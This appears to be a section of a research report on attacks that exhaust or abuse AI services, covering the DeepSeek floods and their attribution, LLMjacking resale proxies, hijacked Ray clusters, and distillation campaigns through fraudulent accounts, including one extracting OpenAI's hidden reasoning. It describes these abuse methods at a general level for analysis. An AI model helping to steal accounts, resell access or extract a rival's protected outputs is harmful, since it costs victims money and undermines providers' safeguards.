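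DeepSeek announced the attacks just after midnight on 28 January, which was still 27 January in Europe and America. To keep its service running, it temporarily limited new registrations to people with mainland Chinese mobile numbers. Existing users could still use the service, according to a Forbes report that Global Times quoted. Developers had more trouble, because the platform for DeepSeek's API remained wholly or partly unavailable into 29 January. Anyone who had downloaded R1, which DeepSeek had released openly, could keep running their own copy.

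The registration limit kept the chat service open to existing users by restricting new sign-ups from other countries when interest in DeepSeek was highest. The company lost potential customers even where its service stayed online.

It is hard to establish how much of the disruption came from the floods. The five waves that NSFOCUS timed before DeepSeek's announcement lasted roughly four hours in total, spread over eight days, while TechTarget (2025) reports that the disruption lasted several days. NSFOCUS evidently missed some floods, since XLab recorded others on different dates. But DeepSeek was also dealing with a sudden rush of real users, and a limit on registrations would help with either problem. The two causes may also have compounded each other if the service was already close to capacity. DeepSeek did not specify the nature of the attacks or who was behind them, and it did not respond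 to TechTarget's questions.

### The claim of an American origin

On 29 January a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the attack had come from the United States. The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* quotes Wang Hui, an expert at QAX, as saying that the attacking machines' network addresses were all "from the US".

That does not match the published figures for the floods. NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attacking infrastructure to the United States, 17% to the United Kingdom and 9% to Australia, with more than half in other countries. Although XLab is part of the same company as Wang, it found that most of the machines sending one type of flood were in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself.

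Wang's statement does fit the large-scale guessing of passwords to DeepSeek accounts that also began early on 28 January. XLab found that every IP address involved was American, but half of them belonged to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. Password guessing is also an attempt to get into accounts, not to exhaust a service.

Even accurately locating the attacking machines would not identify the attacker. The owner of an infected device usually doesn't know it is taking part. The person who controls the botnet may live in another country, and a paying customer in a third. The ChatGPT case is an example. Amazon employees who examined attacks by Anonymous Sudan's tool found that the traffic came from devices that automatically forwarded it for others. Peterson wrote that victims often saw only those devices, which would have been little help in tracing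 the attacks to two brothers from Sudan.

The United States also has so many connected machines that it appears near the top of most lists of flood sources. Cloudflare (2026) ranked it second in the world for the first half of 2026, with 13.4% of the total, behind Brazil with 14.9%. A 20% share in one series of attacks is therefore not strong evidence of an American plot.

XLab also pointed out that the peak on 28 January fell in the early afternoon on the US east coast. The attackers may have been awake then, but a flood at that hour would also have hurt DeepSeek's American customers most. XLab itself said the attackers may have been targeting the overseas service.

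A third argument concerned the botnet operators' culture. Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the Chinese security company Antiy, said Rapper Bot's software suggested a criminal group with an American cultural background, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He judged that HailBot's operators were politically hostile to China because their software contained text meant to incriminate the country. But he conceded that many gangs build botnets from the same leaked code, which makes it hard to trace who controls them.

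### What the Rapper Bot case adds

Xiao may have been right about Rapper Bot's operator. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* alleges that Foltz ran the botnet and, with others, sold access to selected customers. The botnet consisted of roughly 65,000 to 95,000 infected devices, such as video recorders and home routers. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* describes a botnet with the same name and more than 50,000 devices of the same kinds, so it is almost certainly the same one.

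But the customers chose the targets and gave the commands, so an American operator could have served customers from anywhere, including China, where XLab counted more of Rapper Bot's targets than in any other country. The botnet attacked the US Defense Department's network at least three times in 2025, according to the employment news site ClearanceJobs. Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025) reported XLab's finding that the botnet also attacked Musk's social media platform X in March 2025. These attacks look more like the work of a business serving many buyers than a campaign for one country.

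The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention DeepSeek. Its count of more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims begins in April 2025, after the floods against DeepSeek. The link between the botnet and DeepSeek therefore depends on XLab's monitoring. The charge against Foltz is still an allegation.

Investigators took control of the botnet in August 2025, and the companies working with them reported no further attacks from it. If the investigators also recovered records going back to January, they might be able to tell which of the botnet's customers ordered the attack on DeepSeek, but they would still know nothing about HailBot's customers.

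Extortion is another possible motive. XLab found a message in recent versions of Rapper Bot's software demanding $5,000 for protection from future attacks, and prosecutors allege that some of Rapper Bot's customers extorted victims. No such demand to DeepSeek has become public. XLab also noticed that Rapper Bot tended to attack well-known platforms when they were in the news, which would explain the timing of the attack on DeepSeek even if the attackers had no interest in the competition between AI companies.

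### Cloudflare's figures

Two famous cases are weak evidence of how often people attack AI companies. The most widely available statistics come from Cloudflare, which sells protection against floods and so has a reason to emphasise the danger. It sees only attacks that cross its own network, which it says protects more than a fifth of the web.

*Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) states that attack traffic against AI companies rose "by as much as 347%" in September 2025 from the month before, to about four and a half times its previous level. This figure is the highest spike in a sample of leading generative AI services, not an average for the industry. The report does not give the amount of traffic before or after the rise. If a service received very little hostile traffic in August, a single small flood could have produced the whole increase.

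The spike went against the general trend. Across all Cloudflare's customers, attacks of the same broad type fell by 41% from the previous quarter. Yoachimik and Pacheco mention a British opinion poll about AI and a legal review from the same month, but give no evidence that either provoked any attacks.

Floods in general have become more common since then. In the category that made up most of its 2025 total, Cloudflare blocked 5.9 million attacks in the third quarter of 2025 and 23.2 million in the first half of 2026. It counted 18.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier (Cloudflare, 2026). The 347% figure is for a different category, so these numbers don't continue that series.

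The number of the largest attacks, floods of more than a terabit (a trillion bits) per second, rose from 130 in the first quarter of 2026 to 805 in the second, then fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the fall may be due to police action earlier in the year against four large botnets. In a separate operation, authorities in 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of attack-for-hire services and made four arrests. Smaller attacks kept increasing, and new botnets appeared.

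Neither 2026 report gives a separate figure for AI companies, so it is unknown whether the September 2025 increase lasted. All these numbers include attacks that Cloudflare blocked, so they are evidence that people keep trying, but not that AI services are going offline more often.

### Whether a rival or an AI agent was involved

No public evidence links a competing AI company to either attack. Prosecutors blame the ChatGPT attack on the Omer brothers, and their detailed account is supported by server logs and a reported admission. The customer who hired the botnets to attack DeepSeek is unknown. XLab's experts listed commercial competition, theft and state-backed sabotage among the usual motives for attacks on technology companies, but offered no evidence for any of them in this case. The customer could have been a competitor, an extortionist or someone who disliked the company. Proof would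 have to come from payments, messages or an operator's customer records.

There is also no public evidence that an AI agent directed either flood. The indictment describes people writing code, choosing targets and posting about the results. NSFOCUS thought the attackers adjusted quickly after DeepSeek moved its services to a new network address, and attributed this to a professional team. But the next waves it recorded came about 13 hours after DeepSeek's announcement, which left plenty of time for people to react. An agent would have added little for someone who wanted to disrupt an AI service in 2023 or 2025, because they could rent a botnet that already worked.

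## Stolen AI accounts and hijacked computing clusters

Some criminals use AI services and computing power at someone else's expense. They run models through stolen accounts, a practice known as LLMjacking, or take over the clusters of machines on which companies do their own AI work. Unlike someone who pays for a flood against an AI service to make it fail, these criminals need what they hijack to keep working. Security companies have documented both practices since 2024 and report some very large bills for victims, but no outage at an AI provider.

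### The first estimates

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) described attackers who had stolen a customer's cloud credentials and were checking which of ten AI services they could reach. They apparently planned to sell access, because Sysdig found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that passes buyers' requests through a pool of accounts.

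Brucato warned that such a theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. This figure is a calculation of the worst case. It starts from the most that Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, initially let a customer process with Anthropic's Claude 2, which was 500,000 tokens a minute. The average price was $0.016 per thousand tokens, and Brucato assumed that the thief would run at the limit all day in four of Amazon's regions:

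500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

The attackers Sysdig observed ran no real queries during their checks, and Brucato gives no figure for what the account holder paid. Brucato also points out that a thief who uses up an account's whole quota locks out its owner, even though the provider's service is working normally for everyone else.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day, because the newer Claude 3 Opus cost more per token. Sysdig also measured actual use, detecting more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. Apart from two spikes that month, there were only hundreds of requests a day. Thieves can evidently use an account heavily for a few hours, but use on a typical day was far below the worst case.

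About 95% of the prompts were for role-play, in which people chat with invented characters. One user seemed to be a student at a Russian university who needed help with a project on chatbots and had no legal access because of sanctions. Sysdig could read prompts only when attackers used accounts that recorded them, so the more careful thieves are missing from its sample. The users it did see wanted the model's answers and would have gained nothing from an outage.

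### What one reseller's customers used

The best measurement of everyday AI account theft comes from usage statistics displayed by a proxy that resold stolen access. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the proxy handled 132,651 requests and 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days.

The proxy's software valued this use at $21,868, which is too low because it priced every token as input, and providers charge more for output. Sysdig estimated $49,596 by averaging the two prices, which assumes half the tokens were output. That is probably too high. The average request used about 16,700 tokens, and chat programs usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so most of the tokens were probably input. The true value was probably closer to the lower figure, or just under $4,800 a day.

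These sums are the list price of the tokens. Sysdig did not see the bills or identify the owners of the API keys, the secret codes a provider uses to determine which account to charge. Still, the loss seems to have been concentrated. Only one of the 36 keys listed was for Amazon's cloud, yet Claude models running there accounted for more than 80% of the proxy's own cost figure. One Amazon customer may have borne most of the cost, unless the operators had already used up other Amazon accounts that week.

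A buyer paid $30 for 30 days of access. At the lower valuation, a month of use at the same rate would cost about $143,000 at list price, so a reseller paying that price would need nearly 4,800 subscribers to break even. The proxy had 18 users when Sysdig captured the statistics, so its prices make sense only if someone else is paying for the tokens.

Sysdig also wrote that cloud model use could cost several hundred thousand dollars a month. This claim appears to rest on estimates that Sysdig obtained from ChatGPT, rather than on what any victim lost. One of the estimates puts the cost of an IBM service at almost $13 million a month.

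### The largest reported bills

The strongest evidence of actual losses comes from Unit 42, the research and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It has handled cases in which thieves connected stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered and contained the theft. Unit 42 does not name the victims, say how long the charges took to build up, or make clear whether they fell on one customer or several.

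Even so, these were real charges, and far larger than anything Sysdig had measured. Unit 42 attributes such losses partly to how providers bill. Many set no limit on an account's use and total the charges at the end of a billing cycle, so the owner may not notice until the thief has used a great deal. A spending cap would limit the loss, unless the thief could remove it.

Unit 42 calls the resellers in these cases "transfer stations". They advertise mainly on Chinese-language marketplaces. Many of their customers are developers looking for a lower price, and some live in places where the AI companies don't offer their models. Unit 42 reports that these services can generate tens of millions of requests a day. Serving that many requests uses substantial chip capacity, but the requests are for work that people want done.

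### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In January 2026 Pillar Security, another security company, described a marketplace that sold access to models from more than 30 providers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that the marketplace charged 40 to 60% less than the normal price, advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Its operators found and tested other people's AI systems before reselling access to them.

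The attackers were looking for model servers that companies ran themselves and had left open to the internet. Victims of this kind of theft mainly lose computing time on their own chips.

Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, but this number does not measure the size of the marketplace. The sessions came from three groups, and by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' other systems. The sessions are good evidence that attackers constantly search for open AI servers, but they can't show how much computing power real companies lost, because the targets were decoys that Pillar had set up.

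Morin (2026) summarised these findings for Sysdig a month later in *LLMjacking* and concluded that the practice had become an industry. Morin called the findings independent research and added no new measurements, so the evidence for the marketplace still comes only from Pillar. All of these companies sell protection against the thefts they describe.

Pillar calls this the first attributed LLMjacking campaign, but it names only an alias, "Hecker", which appeared on the marketplace's administration page. Cohen and Fogel also linked the marketplace to another service, "publicly accused of DDoS attacks against competitors". If the accusation is true, sellers of AI access have already used resource exhaustion against business rivals, though the businesses involved would be resellers rather than AI labs. Pillar doesn't identify the accuser or the competitors, and the link rests partly on both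 sites using the same Cloudflare name servers, which Cloudflare assigns to many unrelated customers.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over the abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company alleges that some members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, built tools, others sold access to them, and users then made sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited content.

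According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group stole keys from several Microsoft customers and used them to produce thousands of harmful images. Microsoft says their motive was to avoid paying for the service, although it also alleges that they "understood and intended" that their use would deplete the customers' account balances. To support its claim that the group interfered with its property, Microsoft alleges a burden on its computers, but it does not allege an outage.

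In its complaint, Microsoft states only that its costs and the value of the stolen service each exceeded $5,000, the minimum for this type of claim under the federal computer crime law. Much of the cost was the time that staff and outside lawyers spent investigating. As an alternative to proving its losses, Microsoft asks for copyright damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. That would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million for each of two claims, but the law sets the amount per violation, so these totals don't measure how much service the thieves used.

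After the case became public, Microsoft's lawyers received an email with a larger figure. Its sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a group that was "potentially stealing millions from Azure". Microsoft published the message as an example of suspected members trying to blame one another, so it is poor evidence of the amount.

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the known stolen keys so they could no longer be used, and argues that the thefts would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. The complaint alleges that the scheme still went on until at least January 2025, and warns that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more keys. A court order also let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes the result as cutting off the group's revenue, but again gives no amount.

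### Hijacked clusters

Thieves can also take over computing clusters directly, without going through an AI provider. Ray is free software that spreads a large computing job, such as training a model, over many computers. In March 2024 the Israeli company Oligo Security reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters that owners had left exposed to the internet. It named the campaign ShadowRay.

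Hundreds of companies had clusters that were open to attack, though not necessarily breached, and attackers had controlled some of the machines for at least seven months. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, lists organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the victims. Ray's developer disputes that the software has a flaw, because it intended Ray only for closely controlled networks.

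The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, according to an article republished by Vulners, and could also read sensitive data. Mining competes with the owner's work for the same chips, but if it had stopped that work, someone would probably have investigated well before seven months had passed.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a larger campaign, discovered by Oligo in early November 2025, in which attackers used the same weakness to build a botnet that spread by itself from one cluster to the next. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* puts the number of exposed Ray servers in the hundreds of thousands. This figure can't be compared directly with the hundreds of companies in 2024, because one company can run many servers. It too includes servers that nobody had attacked.

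FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) reports that, besides stealing data and mining cryptocurrency, the attackers used the hijacked clusters for DDoS attacks on outside websites and other infrastructure. FastNetMon, which sells DDoS detection tools, was passing on Oligo's research, so its report is not independent confirmation. There is no public evidence that the targets included an AI company's service.

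The report still matters for attribution. If attackers hijacked an AI lab's cluster and used it against a competitor, the competitor's logs would show the attack coming from the lab, even though the lab was also a victim.

In a summary of a conference talk, Elbaz, Oligo's co-founder, adds that the hijackers ran scripts to remove other criminals' mining programs from the clusters, denying those competitors computing capacity. The summary also mentions "billions worth of compute", which presumably refers to the value of the compromised hardware, since no loss on that scale is known.

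AI played a modest part in these crimes. Elbaz found that the ShadowRay attackers used a language model to write some of their malicious code and keep changing it. One of the LLMjackers Sysdig watched asked a model for a script, and Morin mentions intruders who used AI to gain control of a cloud account within minutes. In each case, a person seems to have run the operation and used AI as a tool. None of the accounts describes an agent that chose its own victims or managed a resale business.

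### When a provider changes who pays

Unit 42 found that people whose keys are stolen have "very little recourse" to recover the money. A dispute over a different Amazon service shows that a provider can choose to change this.

In April 2024 the software engineer Maciej Pocwierz wrote publicly about an unexpected bill from Amazon's cloud. Pocwierz had created a private storage bucket, a container for files, and had barely used it. Within about two days the bill exceeded $1,300 because strangers' computers had sent the bucket nearly 100 million requests in a single day. Amazon refused the requests because the senders had no permission, but it charged Pocwierz for them.

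Pocwierz had happened to choose a bucket name that a popular open-source program used as an example in its settings. Copies of the program all over the world were trying to save their backups there, and nobody was attacking Pocwierz.

Amazon cancelled the bill as an exception. After the story spread, it announced in May 2024 that all bucket owners would stop paying for requests from outside their own organisation that it refused for lack of permission. Amazon thus accepted some liability for unwanted use, at least for storage; a participant in the cloud engineers' discussion of 2009 had complained that it accepted none.

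The new rule was easy to apply because Amazon's systems had already rejected the requests as unauthorised. But a request made with a stolen key passes the same check as one from the owner. To cancel the charge, the provider has to work out afterwards which requests came from the thief, and it may suspect the customer of inventing the theft to avoid the bill. It has also used scarce computing time to answer the requests, whereas refusing a storage request takes very little. These differences may explain why AI providers have been slower to absorb such losses, but they don't prevent a company from doing so.

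### Why the thieves want the service to keep working

Resellers of stolen AI access need the provider to stay online, because their customers may go elsewhere if the model stops working. In January 2025, while botnets were flooding DeepSeek with traffic, the developer of one resale proxy added the new R1 model the day after its release, and another proxy had collected 55 DeepSeek keys by the time Sysdig examined it. The people running these proxies would have lost business whenever the attacks took DeepSeek offline.

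A stolen account is worth more if it lasts a month than if its owner closes it after a day, which gives thieves a reason to use it moderately. They have less reason to do so when stolen keys are plentiful, because a reseller can use one heavily and then replace it. Unit 42 expects the credentials from recent large thefts to supply resellers for years. This would explain how people with no wish to harm a victim could still run up a ruinous bill on its account.

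Someone who only wanted to drain an account would behave differently in ways investigators could look for. They would neither use the answers nor sell access, so there would be no marketplace, subscription or payment to trace. They would choose a specific victim, whereas resellers take whatever accounts they can get. They would also give up the money they could have made by selling the stolen keys. None of the cases from 2024 to 2026 fits this description. Where researchers could establish a purpose, it was to get free answers, money, data or mined cryptocurrency.

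Investigators would need more than request counts to tell the difference. Sysdig could work out what the thieves wanted because it could read the prompts and find the proxies selling access, neither of which a customer can do from the bill alone.

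## Fake accounts run for rival labs to copy models

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts and services that resell access to AI models to send millions of requests to American models, and OpenAI made a similar accusation. If they are right, this is the best public evidence that competitors can run a large volume of automated traffic through a lab's service. The accusers say the aim was to copy the models through distillation, and they do not allege disruption.

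### Anthropic's three campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three labs could not have signed up as ordinary customers.

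| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%.

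The number of accounts is a poor guide to each lab's usage. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges overall, but Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 each. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and also served customers unconnected to the labs.

Anthropic gives no start or end dates, so it's impossible to work out a daily rate or how long detection took. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. It then followed the campaign through to the model's launch, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have happened after Anthropic knew about the campaign. Anthropic either chose to keep watching or couldn't shut MiniMax out completely.

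### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed a separate campaign on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of working through a task. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this record. In an experiment OpenAI described in November, models trained on the full record generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on the summaries and final answers, which helps explain why a competitor would want the full record.

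*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the fullest figures. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI "fully disrupted" the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. According to OpenAI, the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

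The campaign therefore lasted about four weeks, but OpenAI may not have known about it the whole time. Johnson writes that the company first spotted the activity on 1 July. OpenAI itself refers only to the "earliest observed activity", which its staff could have found later by searching old logs.

### Wider accusations and the replies

Other accusations appeared throughout the year. In February Google reported that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. That month OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports.

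The US government backed the companies' accusations in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo blamed entities based mainly in China. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three labs that Anthropic had named. The US agencies allege that the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

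Some of the details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating its models, which might explain part of the mismatch. The error is still a reason to be cautious about claims in the advisory that no company has made separately.

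China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The second point is true but does not address the complaint, because Anthropic and the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate method and object to labs using it on models whose owners forbid it.

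Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot came amid rising tension between Washington and Beijing over AI. Moonshot did not respond to questions for The News International's *ChatGPT under attack* (2026).

The most recent allegation against named labs has the weakest evidence. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers reports from late October that the two companies had used OpenAI's flagship model to train newer ones, supposedly turning to it after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. The reports relied largely on anonymous sources and statements from American AI companies, without public technical evidence.

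### How the accusers tied accounts to labs

An accuser has to show that many accounts belong to one operation, and then that a particular company is behind it. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic reports that the accounts behaved identically, followed a coordinated schedule and shared payment methods. This is good evidence of a single operation, but a reseller's accounts might look much the same.

To identify the companies, Anthropic relied mainly on metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions.

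These methods could make attribution firmer than it was for the DeepSeek floods of 2025, when investigators had little beyond the location of infected devices. A lab can see the content of each request, the account that sent it and how the customer paid. But Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how many exchanges it traced directly to a lab's employees and how many it added because they looked similar.

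The purpose of the requests is also hard to prove, because a lab might send a competitor's model thousands of questions just to compare it with its own. Anthropic argues that copying can be recognized by its pattern, since variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. That argument is more persuasive for millions of exchanges about coding than for DeepSeek's 150,000. However, Anthropic also describes prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which are more useful for training than for comparison.

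OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related, so the 15,000 users can't all be counted as Moonshot accounts. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's statement, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons".

Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with the labs they accuse. Anthropic used its statement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and OpenAI has asked Congress to act. Their figures may still be accurate, and the agencies' advisory supports the general accusation, but the agencies may have drawn on the companies' own data.

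None of this establishes that AI agents ran the accounts. Anthropic describes coordinated, repetitive requests, which an ordinary script can send. Anthropic discusses agents mainly as something the labs wanted to build, by collecting examples of Claude using tools and writing code.

### How large the traffic was

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies compare the traffic with normal use. Unit 42 puts the resale trade at tens of millions of requests a day, so all the exchanges Anthropic counted, which were spread over an unknown period, may amount to less than a day of that trade.

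The billions of tokens that the agencies mention are also less impressive than they sound, since the resale proxy that Sysdig examined had 18 users and used 2.2 billion tokens in under five days.

The campaign against OpenAI was smaller still, at least on the two days for which Johnson gives figures. The 16,000 prompts came to four per user. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. If each had sent just one prompt a week, the suspicious prompts would have made up about 0.06% of the total over two days. Their share of computing power may have been higher, because reasoning through a hard problem takes many more tokens than answering a simple question. But OpenAI told Congress in February that ChatGPT was growing by around 10% a month, as The Decoder reports, and ordinary growth at that rate would add far more load.

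The cost to Anthropic depends on the length of the exchanges, which it did not publish. The 16 million exchanges would be worth $160,000 at 2,000 tokens each and $5 per million tokens. They would be worth roughly $1.3 million at about 16,700 tokens each, the average Sysdig recorded on the resale proxy. Both sums are tiny compared with the $70 billion in compute commitments that Anthropic later listed as due within a year.

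Anthropic would have lost even less if it billed the accounts by the token. But the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. If those were flat-rate plans, the American labs probably paid for part of the computing used to copy their models.

The traffic probably had little noticeable effect, since neither Anthropic nor Johnson mentions an outage or slowdown. Both companies were trying to persuade governments that the campaigns were dangerous, so they had a reason to report any harm to paying customers, even if a lab might otherwise prefer not to admit that a competitor had slowed its service.

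### Why a copier needs the service to work

Distillation depends on a steady supply of answers. If a lab collects them in advance and trains on them later, an outage delays the collection. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. In such training, the lab's own model attempts a task, a second model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. If the grader goes offline, a run that uses live scores has to wait.

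The labs' reported behaviour fits this need. Anthropic thought DeepSeek coordinated its accounts partly to "improve reliability". When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The agencies allege that MiniMax's engineers also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to develop their own software, so an outage would have delayed their daily work.

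Copying a rival's model is attractive because it saves computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which its developers are trying to overcome. A lab with such a shortage benefits when a competitor's chips keep working. Overloading them would cut off the model outputs it copies and prompt the competitor to look more closely at its traffic.

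A lab that had finished copying would have less to lose from an outage and might still control thousands of accounts. But MiniMax's quick move to the new Claude model suggests that labs rarely finish copying, because each release gives them more to copy. The campaigns are good evidence that a competitor can gain large-scale access, but provide no evidence that one intended to disrupt the service.

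### Bans, restrictions and shared warnings

Both companies closed accounts. OpenAI also fixed the bug that exposed its models' reasoning, improved its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring, while Anthropic tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters most often exploited. On 20 November, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which sets out its approach to detection and enforcement. The company was banning thousands of coordinated accounts, and tens of thousands in some weeks, with bans rising markedly in the summer. In the busiest weeks, it removed about as many accounts as Anthropic counted across all three campaigns.

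Such large numbers also suggest that bans don't last. Anthropic acknowledges that a new account replaces each banned one, and Just Security reports that this happened within hours. OpenAI says it wants copiers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost, which is a more modest goal than stopping them. Anthropic's ban on sales to China also had limited effect, since the labs could buy access from resellers.

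The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could spoil a copied model, but it would do little against someone trying to exhaust a service, who has no use for the answers. It might also harm a customer whom the lab wrongly suspects. The agencies also advise labs to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, or that reach maximum use as soon as they open. This would help against both copying and attempts to exhaust a service, because it reveals heavy use whatever the customer's purpose.

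A single lab sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own service. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are accurate, Anthropic's stronger defences moved some of the traffic to OpenAI. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resale platforms to compare their records. Anthropic shares technical indicators of abuse with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and the White House planned to give American AI companies information about the campaigns.

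OpenAI shared its findings from July with governments and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI companies belong to. It had particular reason to, because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness. Warnings that take days to arrive can still help against a campaign like the one in July, which lasted four weeks. A traffic flood can take a service offline within minutes, so the same channels would help less against one unless the companies could exchange warnings almost immediately.

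## Outages and overloads that had no attacker

AI services often fail without anyone attacking them. In March 2026, a surge of new users brought Claude down, and one morning in September of that year, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within 90 minutes of each other. Automated programs have also strained websites and computing clusters by accident. Anyone who suspects sabotage has to rule out such causes first.

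### Claude's outage of 2 March 2026

On 2 March 2026, thousands of people lost access to Claude's website and to Claude Code. Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC, and most people who reported problems could not log in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026). The company restored its services about four hours later, but within an hour it was investigating new errors on one of its models.

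Anthropic blamed a shortage of capacity during "unprecedented demand". That explanation is plausible. The previous week, President Trump had ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Over the weekend, Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart. Anthropic reported record daily sign-ups and a 60% increase in free users since January.

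The same events would also have made an attack easy to believe, because Anthropic was in a bitter public dispute when its service failed. Nobody has produced evidence of an attack, but Anthropic published no traffic figures, so outsiders can't rule out that some of the load was hostile, as it was when DeepSeek faced floods of attack traffic and a rush of real users at the same time.

The login errors also suggest that the chips running the models may not have been the bottleneck. The login system is separate from the models, and too many people logging in at once can overload it while the chips still have spare capacity. Early reports described the API as working normally, but Anthropic later found that some API functions were failing.

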